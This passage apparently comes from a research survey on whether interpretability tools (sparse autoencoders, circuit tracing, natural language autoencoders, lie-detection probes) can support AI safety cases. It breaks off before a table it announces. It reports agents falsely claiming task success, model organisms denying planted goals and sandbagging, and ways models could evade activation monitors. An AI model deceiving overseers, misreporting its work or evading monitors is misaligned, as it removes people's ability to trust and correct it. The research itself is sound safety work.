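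Smith and colleagues decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but still expected the method to help with puzzling failures. For example, they had used it to discover that prompts in their two training datasets differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, which a probe could have used as a shortcut. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods gave similar results for this kind of debugging too.

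### What circuit tracing leaves unexplained

A list of features shows what a model represents, but not how it gets from a question to an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by building a more readable stand-in for the model. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between words, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at each word. Ameisen and colleagues train a network called a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the MLPs using sparse features. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The stand-in uses the transcoder in place of the MLPs and keeps the model's original attention layers.

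The largest stand-in for an 18-layer model chose the same next word-piece as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so that easy cases would not inflate the score.

To study a particular prompt, researchers measure how far the transcoder's output is from the real one at every layer and word, and add the difference back as a correction so that the two match exactly. They also fix the attention patterns at their values from the original run. The result is a graph of how features influence each other and the output. The corrections appear in it as "error nodes", which have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, because the method can't explain where the errors come from.

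In one example the model completes the acronym of an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group. The prompt supplies the N, and the model adds "DAG". The graph shows three main paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their first letters. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by affecting where the model's attention goes. Their method records what information moved between words but not why the model moved it.

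The full graph can have millions of arrows, so researchers cut it down before reading it. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

The corrections make the graph match the model's output on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the graph is faithful. Ameisen and colleagues therefore strengthen or weaken a feature and check whether the real model changes as the graph predicts. Across their prompts, the effects were generally in the predicted direction, with some deviations. Faithfulness requires this kind of intervention test, but getting the direction generally right is a loose standard for a safety case.

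More recent papers report two scores for how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the output through features alone. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from features or words rather than errors, weighted by the node's influence. Both scores take the attention patterns as given, so even a perfect completeness score would not mean that the graph accounts for the model's whole computation.

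*CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a software library for this work, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 on two small models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Its transcoders explained 70% to 80% of the variance. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.617 for replacement and 0.902 for completeness on a larger model, Qwen3-8B. The two scores can differ this much because errors accumulate along a path. If every node gets 90% of its input from explained sources, only 59% of the influence on a five-step path avoids the error nodes (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

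The transcoder that Zhuo and colleagues trained left 27% of the variance unexplained on average. When they gave every layer the same number of active features, more than 40% went unexplained in layers 15 to 19, in the middle of the model. Their method, which moves features to the layers that need them most, reduced the unexplained variance in those layers by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points.

The part of a circuit that people interpret can be smaller still. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes circuits that scored only 0.21 for faithfulness as circuit researchers define it, where 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour. Removing the error nodes, the part nobody had interpreted, severely disrupted the model, so the readable part of the circuit worked only together with them.

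### Different explanations of the same behaviour

A circuit that reproduces a behaviour perfectly may not be the only one that does. For example, a lamp might be on when exactly one of two switches is up. One network could compute this as "at least one switch is up, and not both", and another as "the first is up and the second is down, or the second is up and the first is down". Both give the same answer for all four settings of the switches, so no test of their answers can show which computation a network uses. Someone who could look inside the network and disable one part at a time could tell them apart.

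Researchers first have to decide what the parts of a language model are. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second sparse autoencoder on the features of the first and found that many could be broken down into smaller features. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A circuit drawn with one set of features will therefore have different parts from a circuit drawn with another, even if both lead to the same output. Leask and colleagues suggest that researchers either look for better units by other means or choose the size of sparse autoencoder that suits their task.

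The corrections in circuit tracing make this problem worse. They would make any transcoder's output match the model's exactly on the chosen prompt, however badly the transcoder was trained. Two transcoders could therefore produce different graphs for the same answer, with no mismatch on that prompt to show which is wrong. Interventions can sometimes rule out some of these graphs, but in tests by Korznikov and colleagues, the handicapped sparse autoencoders did as well as the ordinary ones at editing the model.

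If a developer presents a circuit in which a model reaches its answer by a harmless route, the circuit shows that a harmless explanation fits the behaviour. A more worrying explanation might fit equally well. A developer who tries several sets of features could also unintentionally report the most reassuring graph. In the safety case, the developer would need to explain how it chose the circuit, what alternatives it tried and which interventions distinguished between them.

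### How a natural language autoencoder learns to write

Natural language autoencoders describe an activation in ordinary sentences instead of using a fixed list of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one built from two modified copies of the model under study.

The first copy is the verbaliser. It receives a fixed prompt asking for a description, and the activation takes the place of one word-piece in that prompt. The verbaliser then writes a few short paragraphs. The second copy is the reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the paragraphs and outputs a list of numbers, its estimate of the original activation. Training aims to make the average squared distance between the two as small as possible:

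loss = E‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Here h is the activation, V(h) is the verbaliser's text and R turns that text back into an activation. The researchers scale every activation to the same length, so the loss measures only how closely the reconstruction's direction matches the original's. For the Claude models in their main evaluations, they took activations from a layer about two-thirds of the way through.

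An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, because the model has never received one of its own middle-layer activations as input. Training therefore begins with a supervised stage. The researchers cut off ordinary texts at random points and ask another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to list what a language model would need to be "thinking about" to predict what comes next. They train the verbaliser to produce this list from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the list. After this stage, the pair usually explains 30% to 40% of the variance. Claude is given the text but not the activation, so the explanations the verbaliser first learns to imitate are educated guesses.

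The second stage is reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes several explanations for each activation, and the reconstructor turns each one back into an activation. The explanations with the smallest errors earn the highest rewards, which makes the verbaliser more likely to write similar ones. Meanwhile, the reconstructor trains on the same explanations. A penalty keeps the writing close to its original style. In early runs without the supervised stage, the text sometimes became garbled even as reconstruction improved.

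Reconstruction improves throughout this stage, but more and more slowly, and the finished autoencoders explained between 60% and 80% of the variance. Training never rewards an explanation for being true.

### What the explanations get right and wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited their explanations to test whether they had anything to do with the model's behaviour. In one case, the couplet that the model planned to end with "rabbit", they changed the explanation's rabbit words to mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference between the two activations. They added that difference, at an adjustable strength, to the model's own activation at the end of the first line. The model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and usually chose "mouse" or "house" instead. The intervention worked cleanly only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such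 as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

The word "mouse" appeared in the edited explanation, so the intervention might just have made the model more likely to write it. In a second experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and added the resulting difference to the activation. Odd answers became much more common, and the edit had a larger effect than a random change of direction. The edit did not name any number for the model to repeat, so this is better evidence that the explanation captured something the model was using. The original behaviour was fragile, though, and did not seem to recur when the researchers used the public version of the model.

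Both experiments support the general theme of an explanation, but the individual claims are much less reliable. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the theme of a text were right more often than claims about names or details, and that true claims were more likely to recur across neighbouring words. Deleting a true claim also tended to damage reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims were false.

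*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such errors are in explanations from the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. A judge model split each explanation into separate claims and compared them with the source text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. For example, one source gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gave "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The explanations still contained enough correct information for another model, given only an explanation, to pick out the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

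These error rates may overstate how often the explanations are wrong, because a claim can lack support in the text and still be true of the model. For example, the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit" before the word had appeared in the poem. Invented names, however, are mistakes.

Researchers disagree about whether more training makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects both increased.

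Part of the problem may be that the reward ignores some useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. An explanation that narrows this to "east or west" is informative, but those two directions average to zero, just as all four do. The reconstructor's best single guess therefore doesn't improve, and the verbaliser gets no extra reward. Flow-NLA, the alternative that Lek and colleagues propose, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards the explanation for helping to remove the noise. Once the explanation has narrowed the options to east and west, even a very noisy copy is often enough to choose between them. On Gemma-3-12B, Flow-NLA reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78% to 61%, while the explanations remained about as useful for prediction.

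### Starting from false descriptions

The supervised stage begins with another model's guesses. In 2026, researchers tested what happens if those guesses are wrong, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They ran Anthropic's published code and changed only the descriptions that Claude wrote for that stage.

In the mildest version, they added a sentence to every description saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbaliser learned to repeat it, but reinforcement learning removed it completely within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. They then had Claude work a love of Carthage into the descriptions as metaphors. After 200 steps, Carthage appeared in only 0.6% of explanations. Explanations have limited length, so words that don't help the reconstructor take up space that more useful words could fill. This result is encouraging because it suggests that training can remove an irrelevant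 bias in the first descriptions.

In the main experiment, Claude was asked to identify the important features of each text and then write something related but false. One text advertised a workshop on Latin American textile art, and Claude's description placed the craft's origin in fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. Some of Claude's statements were still true, and it nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly.

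The researchers ran the trained autoencoders on 1,000 new texts. Claude Opus 4.8 split the explanations into claims and scored each claim against the text, allowing partial credit. The researchers called the accurate claims "plausible" rather than "true" because a claim can match the text without describing what the model was computing.

| First descriptions | Variance explained before reinforcement learning | Variance explained after | Plausible claims before | Plausible claims after |
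|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder that started from false descriptions almost caught up with the normal one on reconstruction, scoring 0.68 to its 0.70, although 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. As the normal autoencoder's reconstruction improved, its share of plausible claims fell by nearly two-thirds, but it still made plausible claims about eleven times as often as the other. Someone who saw only the final reconstruction scores could not detect this difference.

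The researchers noted that they used one small, fairly old model and only 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as Anthropic used. Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 did considerably better. About 64% of its claims about themes were plausible, along with 28% of those about named things and 24% of those about details. But the shortage of documents is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because 93% of the claims from Anthropic's released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, one of the four that Lek and colleagues examined, were unsupported or contradicted. The comparison with Opus 4.6 also strengthens the main point, since that autoencoder explained only 0.61 of the variance, less than either of the small ones, yet a far larger share of its claims were plausible.

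False text could allow good reconstruction in two ways. The first is that reconstruction may rely mostly on a small amount of accurate information in the explanations. The researchers found some support for this when they trained another autoencoder on only the last paragraph of Claude's descriptions, which deals with the end of the text, and it scored 0.67 on reconstruction. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested the same idea on the released Qwen autoencoder by changing one specific claim at a time to a false alternative. Reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. This is a lower bound, because the test often missed information known to be in the activation. But rewording the explanations barely affected reconstruction, while masking their content words ruined it, which suggests that the score depends on the explanations' general meaning.

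The other possibility is a private code, in which false words carry real information that only the reconstructor can use. Dingeto found such codes in all five standard runs on small artificial models, where the true content of every activation was known. They seem less important in the released autoencoders, where Fraser-Taliente and colleagues lost little reconstruction quality when they paraphrased explanations or translated them into French. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* also reports that rewording had little effect. Either way, an accurate reconstruction doesn't show that the explanation is true.

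Dingeto proposes changing the model under study instead of the autoencoder. While the model trains, small extra classifiers keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations, so that a separate probe can check what the verbaliser writes about them. In a test on a small language model, Dingeto edited explanations to include false claims while keeping their reconstruction scores high. The probe still ranked true claims above false ones 95% of the time, compared with 51% for a probe on a model without the extra training. The method covers only facts that developers choose in advance, and it requires them to train the model differently.

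### Explanations as hypotheses

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the explanations to generate hypotheses, which they test by other methods. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations kept referring to Russian well before the model replied, and before the prompt contained any obvious cue. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples that paired an English translation of the prompt with an answer in the original language. Because the researchers could inspect the data, the discovery did not depend on the explanations being accurate.

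In another case they gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. A circuit-tracing graph supported this account, showing that features for a number ending in 91 were active before the model used the calculator. Circuit tracing also has gaps, but it works differently, so the agreement is still some evidence for the account.

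This is a reasonable reply to the finding that most individual claims are wrong, because researchers can still learn from an unreliable claim by checking it against other evidence. But the reply works only if the claims are good enough hints to be worth following, and *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found that for ordinary behaviour they may not be.

The researchers tested whether AI agents could predict which edits to a prompt would change a model's behavior. In one of the many cases they collected, the model Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but only once in 30 after they renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Some agents saw only the transcript. Others could also consult a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations.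 None of the three tools improved the predictions. This held for both models studied and for agents from three AI companies.

Karvonen and colleagues looked at why and found that the tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them. Outputs from natural language autoencoders included this link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Faithfulness concerns causes, so it helps little to list the concepts a model represents without identifying what led to its answer. However, the test only let agents read activations, because an agent that could change them might have run the experiment instead of predicting its result. The same kinds of tool have also helped in audits of models with planted goals, where there is something specific and unusual to find.

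The claims that safety cases most need are harder to confirm. Researchers could check a dataset for the faulty Russian examples, but no dataset records what a model intends. Šekrst and Geld compare the explanations to people's reports of their own reasons, which psychologists have found can differ from the processes that govern people's behaviour. A hypothesis about a model's intentions remains unconfirmed without other evidence, even if it appears in many explanations.

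A source of hypotheses also cannot show that nothing is wrong. Each description from a natural language autoencoder covers one layer at one word and takes about 500 word-pieces to write. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every word of a transcript longer than about ten thousand word-pieces, so auditors have to choose where to look. A confirmed finding can defeat a claim that a model is safe, but auditors who find nothing may have read the wrong words, or the verbaliser may have left out the part that mattered.

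## Showing that a model is not deceiving its overseers

A developer who claims that a model is not deceiving anyone has to argue from having found no deception. That argument requires a detector that would have found deception if there were any. Most candidate detectors are probes.

### Two versions of the claim

In November 2024 Roger Grosse published "Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components" on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog. ASL-4 is one of the higher risk levels in Anthropic's safety policy, and the sketches outline how a developer might argue that a model at that level will not sabotage its work. In the sketch that relies on interpretability, the developer uses a method such as a sparse autoencoder to find "features of high concern", for example an intent to carry out a harmful plan, and then monitors them wherever the model runs. If these features activate "more than a handful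 of times in deployment", the developer reverts to a weaker model.

In *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform*, Goldowsky-Dill quotes this rule and asks how anyone would find such features. A sparse autoencoder learns only features that are active on some of its training inputs, and an intent to cause a catastrophe should almost never be active in normal use. Telling the model to act on such an intent probably won't be enough, since a safe model should refuse. Developers could learn the features from a version of the model without safety training, or from transcripts of harmful behaviour that the model did not write, but those features might not work in the deployed model. A commenter agreed that this was an open problem and suggested combining features. For example, an alarm might require that a feature for harmful intent is active while features that attribute the thought to a fictional character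 are not.

Grosse presented the sketch as an unfinished argument. A forum discussion of the post, *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components*, quotes its disclaimer that none of the sketches "fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk".

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that developers must be able to make with confidence if they are to continue developing frontier AI safely:

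- Training did not reward subversion, which means attempts by a model to undermine its own alignment and control mechanisms or those of its successors.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming suggest that the model has no propensity for subversion.
- The model never attempted subversion during internal deployment.
- Overseers would detect subversive reasoning.

The claim about detection supports the claims about evaluations and internal deployment, because a record of no attempts is weak evidence if nobody would have noticed one. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months inside OpenAI examining all four areas.

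A silent detector can support a claim like Grosse's or Apollo's only if five premises hold:

1. Deception leaves a trace in the model's activations.
2. The detector responds to that trace, and not to something that merely accompanies it.
3. The detector works on real strategic deception, although researchers built it from other examples.
4. It keeps working when the model, or the training that shapes the model, pushes against it.
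5. It misses few cases at a rate of false alarms that the developer can tolerate.

### Whether deception leaves a trace

The trace to expect depends on the kind of deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) borrows a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape alone. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets the door opened, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs to change an opponent's beliefs, and would act differently if those beliefs were different. The paper focuses on strategic deception, which resembles the bluff. Developers can often measure and correct the simpler kinds with ordinary methods, but a model that deceives strategically might also try to defeat those methods.

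Strategic deception, like bluffing at cards, requires keeping track of both the truth and what the other party believes. A model fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice could do so without tracking either. It has probably learned a response to the name and isn't trying to make Alice believe anything, so even a perfect detector of strategic deception might not flag it.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that a model may need to be aware of its misaligned goal in many different contexts to pursue a coherent plan without getting caught, so a lie detector may have something to detect in the most dangerous models. But they also think developers could train a model that has a misaligned goal and is not aware enough of it to report it, even when honest. A lie detector would not flag this model's denial of the goal, because the denial would not be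 a lie.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct evidence that lying leaves a trace in a model's activations. The experiment used model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have some fault so that they can study it. Two model organisms denied having a particular hidden goal, but only one was lying. The researchers removed the models' reasoning so that the transcripts had the same structure and a reader could not tell which model was lying. A probe on the activations separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest statement, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. With a threshold set on the same kind of data it was trained on, the probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

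So a probe can detect at least some lies even when the text shows no sign of them. The experiment can't show that a probe would work on every deceptive model, because the researchers had to know about the hidden goal to run it.

### The truth or the expected answer

A probe can pass its tests perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. Jayabahu (2026) demonstrates this with a game in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. A language model's instructions contain a secret bit, and the model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to read the true bit from the model's activations, using only conversations with allies. In these conversations the true bit always matches the answer the game prescribes, so the training data can't show which of the two the probe has learned to read. Jayabahu calls this problem perfect aliasing.

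In conversations with rivals, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always opposite. For any probe trained on allies and tested on rivals, it follows that:

AUROC for the true bit + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to produce a version of Gemma-2-9B that lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 at reading the true bit from the model's last layer, so the truth could still be decoded there. A probe trained only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on the same activations, which a researcher could mistake for evidence that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

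A score near 0 is as informative as a score near 1, because a researcher can reverse it. Someone monitoring a deployed model can't do this, because they would need to know which conversations were deceptive to know when to reverse the score.

The choice of training prompts can matter just as much. Jayabahu tested two probes on Llama-3.1-8B that differed only in the version of the instructions used to train them. Both were 100% accurate on new conversations with allies, but on the same set of conversations with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. A developer who reports that a probe passed validation on honest conversations has therefore not ruled out that it fails almost completely on deceptive ones.

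The game is very simple. Its prompt states the bit, so the successful probe may just be reading the model's stored copy of the prompt. When Jayabahu made the model work out the bit itself, none of the versions deceived reliably enough for a proper test. The solution, training on honest and deceptive conversations together, also requires labelled examples of the model deceiving someone.

Even a probe that tracks truth may read something that has little influence on what the model says. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) asked models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. With this persona, the models called 41% to 89% of the period's false beliefs true, compared with 3% to 6% without it. The truth probes' readings also moved towards "true", which suggests that the probes were reading the beliefs behind the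 answers. But when Ghosh removed the truth directions from the activations, the persona's effect on the answers shrank by only 0% to 13%, so most of the effect must have reached the answers by another route. Ghosh tested only linear probes, and is less confident about the mechanism than about the effect.

Like the alarm in the loan example, a monitor can work without being faithful if its signal and the deception always occur together. But Ghosh's persona shifted the truth probes towards "true" while the models stated falsehoods, so a monitor using these probes could miss a model that says false things in character. A developer that can't show that deception depends on the signal needs another reason to expect the two to keep occurring together in new cases.

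### The shortage of labelled examples

Smith and colleagues argue that researchers have too few examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, because the label depends on a model's beliefs and goals.

Smith and colleagues discuss a language model that other researchers had trained to summarise loan applications. A second copy of the model read each summary and made the decision. The training data favoured applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically, which passed the bias on without alerting the monitor. It might have planned this concealment or just picked up a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely in such a narrow task, but finding out would take further experiments. Without them, we can't say whether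 a deception detector should flag this case.

Researchers can investigate such cases by changing what the model believes about its audience. The same approach works for the dog. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, it has probably learned a reflex. However, investigating each behaviour this way takes careful work, and a detector's test set needs many examples.

AI assistants rarely deceive people unprompted, so most test sets for deception rely on easier methods, often placing the model in a fictional scenario that encourages it to deceive. A model in such a scenario may intend to mislead someone, or it may just be playing its assigned role. Prompts can also change what a model appears to believe, so it might contradict something it said elsewhere and still be sincere.

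Researchers can avoid questions about intent by looking for false statements that the model believes to be false. Hollinsworth et al. and Cooney et al. both do this, although it leaves out statements that are misleading but true. Researchers still have to establish what the model believes. Cooney et al. surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that the models believed their supposed lies were false. A model trained to say the sky is green might now believe it, or might only have learned to repeat the words. If a detector doesn't flag that model, the detector may not be wrong. Both good and bad results from earlier tests are therefore hard to interpret.

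*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) relies on records of what an agent did. The benchmark has 477 versions of everyday tasks in simulated applications such as email, shopping and payments. Each version puts the agent under pressure, for example by giving it a corrupted file or limiting how often it can search. In one task, a user asks the agent to return a cabinet and forward the return label to a friend, but the attachment is unreadable. One agent told the user this. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the label's original filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher on task completion.

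An AI judge compares each agent's report with the record and looks for three kinds of deception: false claims, evasive wording about a known problem, and the omission of a known fact that the user should have been told. These labels are much more reliable than guesses about intent, but they don't explain why the agent reported what it did. The judge labels a report evasive or incomplete only if it finds that the agent already knew of the problem when it wrote the report. It labels a claim false whenever the record contradicts it, so some of these cases could be careless mistakes.

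No method completely solves the problem. Cooney and colleagues point out that proving a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore build tests only from lies they can already detect in some other way. The lies that matter most to a safety case may be ones that no existing method can detect, and measured detection rates don't cover those.

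### Models with planted goals

In Grosse's sketch, a red team checks the whole approach by trying to build a misaligned model that misbehaves in a particular situation without the developer's tests catching it. Researchers have since run simpler versions of this exercise on models with planted goals and habits, but they didn't train the models to beat the detectors.

Cooney and colleagues built 13 model organisms from two 27-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen. Some invented academic citations in answers about AI safety, some did badly on purpose on maths questions asked in English, and some secretly assumed that the user was a woman. When a user asked one of these last models to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it reasoned that the user was female and used the feminine forms. When the user asked directly whether it thought they were male or female,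 it wrote in its reasoning that it knew but should deny it, then told the user that it had no information. This visible reasoning is evidence that the model did hold a belief about the user's gender.

The researchers tried four detectors. One was an AI judge that read the chain of thought. Another used the probabilities of the model's yes-or-no answers to unrelated follow-up questions. The other two were probes, including a new one that reads the model's activations while it answers a question about whether it lied. For comparison, they also tested the detectors on models that had merely been prompted to lie about trivia. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly passed. Guessing scores 0.5.

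Detectors that did well on prompted lies did not always do well on lies that models had been trained to tell. The three detectors that did not read the chain of thought had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85 on prompted lies from the models' original versions. On the model organisms, which had been trained to lie, their medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, with the new probe scoring highest. The judge that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, but the comparison favoured it because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs. Across 31 open models, all four detectors tended to catch prompted lies better in more capable models.

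Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector can be one useful tool among many, even if it responds to misbehaviour in general rather than to lying. The strong hope is that it can support confident claims about beliefs, for example that there is at least a 95% probability that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. They concluded in June 2026 that the weak hope was plausible and the strong hope was far from achievable.

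Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues reported probes that were highly effective in the same setting. Their dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Nearly all the lies in it contradict something stated earlier in the same transcript, so they are easy to label regardless of which model reads them. Their most powerful probe is a small neural network that combines activations from six layers and many words, whereas a linear probe usually reads one layer at one word. Although the probes were trained mostly on lies that anyone could check, they also caught lies about hidden goals that were not visible in the text. The earlier failure therefore seems to have come more from the probes' limitations than from missing information in the activations.

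The same approach worked on agents secretly carrying out a second task. In 14 scenarios from the SHADE-Arena benchmark, researchers gave an agent an ordinary job and, in some runs, also told it to pursue a hidden side task. After every action, they inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest AI monitor that read the agent's actions without its reasoning. On another benchmark, BashArena, the AUROCs were 0.980 and 0.976.

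These results still fall short of what the safety case needs. The agents had instructions to pursue the side task, so they were concealing an assignment rather than a goal of their own. On BashArena, the researchers had to ask specifically about a "hidden side task" because vaguer questions produced too many false alarms in long episodes. Auditors who don't know what form the deception might take can't tailor their question like this. Only 5.5% of the FIBS transcripts include reasoning, and most describe situations that are simple or unrealistic for a frontier model. *SynthDeception* (2026) addresses the lack of realism with a synthetic dataset of agents working in several fields. Researchers can use it to train new probes and to test the ones from FIBS. Even realistic scenarios would not show how the probes perform on a model that has developed its own reasons to deceive.

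The experiment on hidden goals suggests a practical use for auditors. Suppose an auditor lists 100 goals that a model might have and asks about each one. If one of them is real and the measured rates hold, the probe has a 94% chance of flagging it, along with about three others by mistake. The auditor would then have about four goals to investigate instead of 100. But the probe can only flag goals the auditor thought to list, so a clean result doesn't rule out others. Evidence from automated audits is also mixed. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite work in which access to a model's internals gave an AI auditor no advantage.

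### Pressure against the detector

Of the four claims, this one most needs adversarial robustness, because strategic deception includes trying to go unnoticed. A deceptive model that understands how its overseers work has a reason to avoid whatever they measure.

A developer can select for undetectable deception even if the models do nothing to evade the detector. If the developer discards every candidate model that the detector flags, any deceptive models it can't detect will remain, and running the detector again would not find them.

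Grosse's sketch relies partly on the assumption, quoted in *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components*, that a model that had never received a training signal for manipulating its own activations would need implausible abilities to work out how. Grosse adds that a real safety case would have to justify this assumption. One commenter proposed testing it by asking models to write a travel guide to San Francisco while keeping their feature for the Golden Gate Bridge as inactive as possible, and seeing whether larger models do it better.

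The assumption no longer helps if developers use the detector in training, which they may be tempted to do because a good detector could teach a model to be honest. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, studied a cautious version of this idea. Developers often train a model on people's choices between pairs of responses, but people may prefer a plausible lie. In this version, a probe examines the responses first and sends any that it flags to a more expensive expert. The researchers simulated the choices by giving a truthful response a value of 1, a lie that the probe missed a value of 2 and a lie that it caught a value of −1. The probability of choosing the truthful response was:

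P(truth chosen) = exp(value of truth) / (exp(value of truth) + exp(value of lie))

With these values, an undetected lie beats the truth 73% of the time, while a detected lie beats it only 12% of the time. Training therefore discourages lies the probe catches and encourages those it misses.

The results depended heavily on how many lies the probe caught. *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* (Cundy, 2025) describes an earlier study that used 65,000 synthetic conversations. Good detectors produced overwhelmingly honest models, because a sensitive detector leaves few successful lies for a model to learn from. With poor detectors, more than 80% of responses became deceptive. *Avoiding AI Deception* adds that when researchers used the same detector setting in training and testing, the models that still lied almost always did so without triggering the detector.

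In the later study, the researchers set the probe to catch 99% of the lies in its original data. After training, 34% of the responses from a model with one billion parameters were lies that the probe missed, compared with 14% for a model with 405 billion parameters. The improvement with size is encouraging, but a safety case that relied on the 1% miss rate measured before training would have been badly wrong. Training a new probe on the finished model's activations did not noticeably change the results. The simulated choices were designed to reward undetected lies, so ordinary training might apply less pressure, although nobody knows how much less. The probe could also produce too many false alarms to be practical if its training data differed from the data used to train the model.

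When training rewards a model for evading a monitor of its activations, the model can learn to do so. Keeping the model close to its original version can help prevent this.

A developer can reduce the pressure by keeping a detector out of training. Grosse's sketches include a precaution against training on the measurements that a safety case relies on, and Apollo's first claim requires that training has not rewarded subversion. These precautions cover what developers do deliberately, but developers who repeatedly change their training methods after seeing a detector's results still select for models that the detector does not flag.

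### What silence is worth

Zhang and colleagues used their labelled agent transcripts to train probes and reported that they detected 56.8% of deceptive cases at a false alarm rate of 2%. With a false alarm rate of 1%, they detected 18.9%. Bayes' rule again gives the value of silence from such a probe, with *s* as the share of deceptive episodes it flags and *f* as the share of honest ones it flags by mistake:

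odds of deception afterwards = odds of deception before × (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*)

For the first pair of rates, the factor is 0.432/0.98, or about 0.44, so the absence of a flag from the probe cuts the odds of deception by a little more than half. For the second pair, the factor is 0.811/0.99, or about 0.82, so the odds fall by only about 18%. These calculations simplify by treating the published figures as rates per episode, although the study trained separate probes for its three kinds of deception.

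The result also depends on how common deception was to begin with. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents and found that the agent seriously misrepresented its success in around 2% of them. The table shows how silence would change a starting probability of 2%, using rates from several studies.

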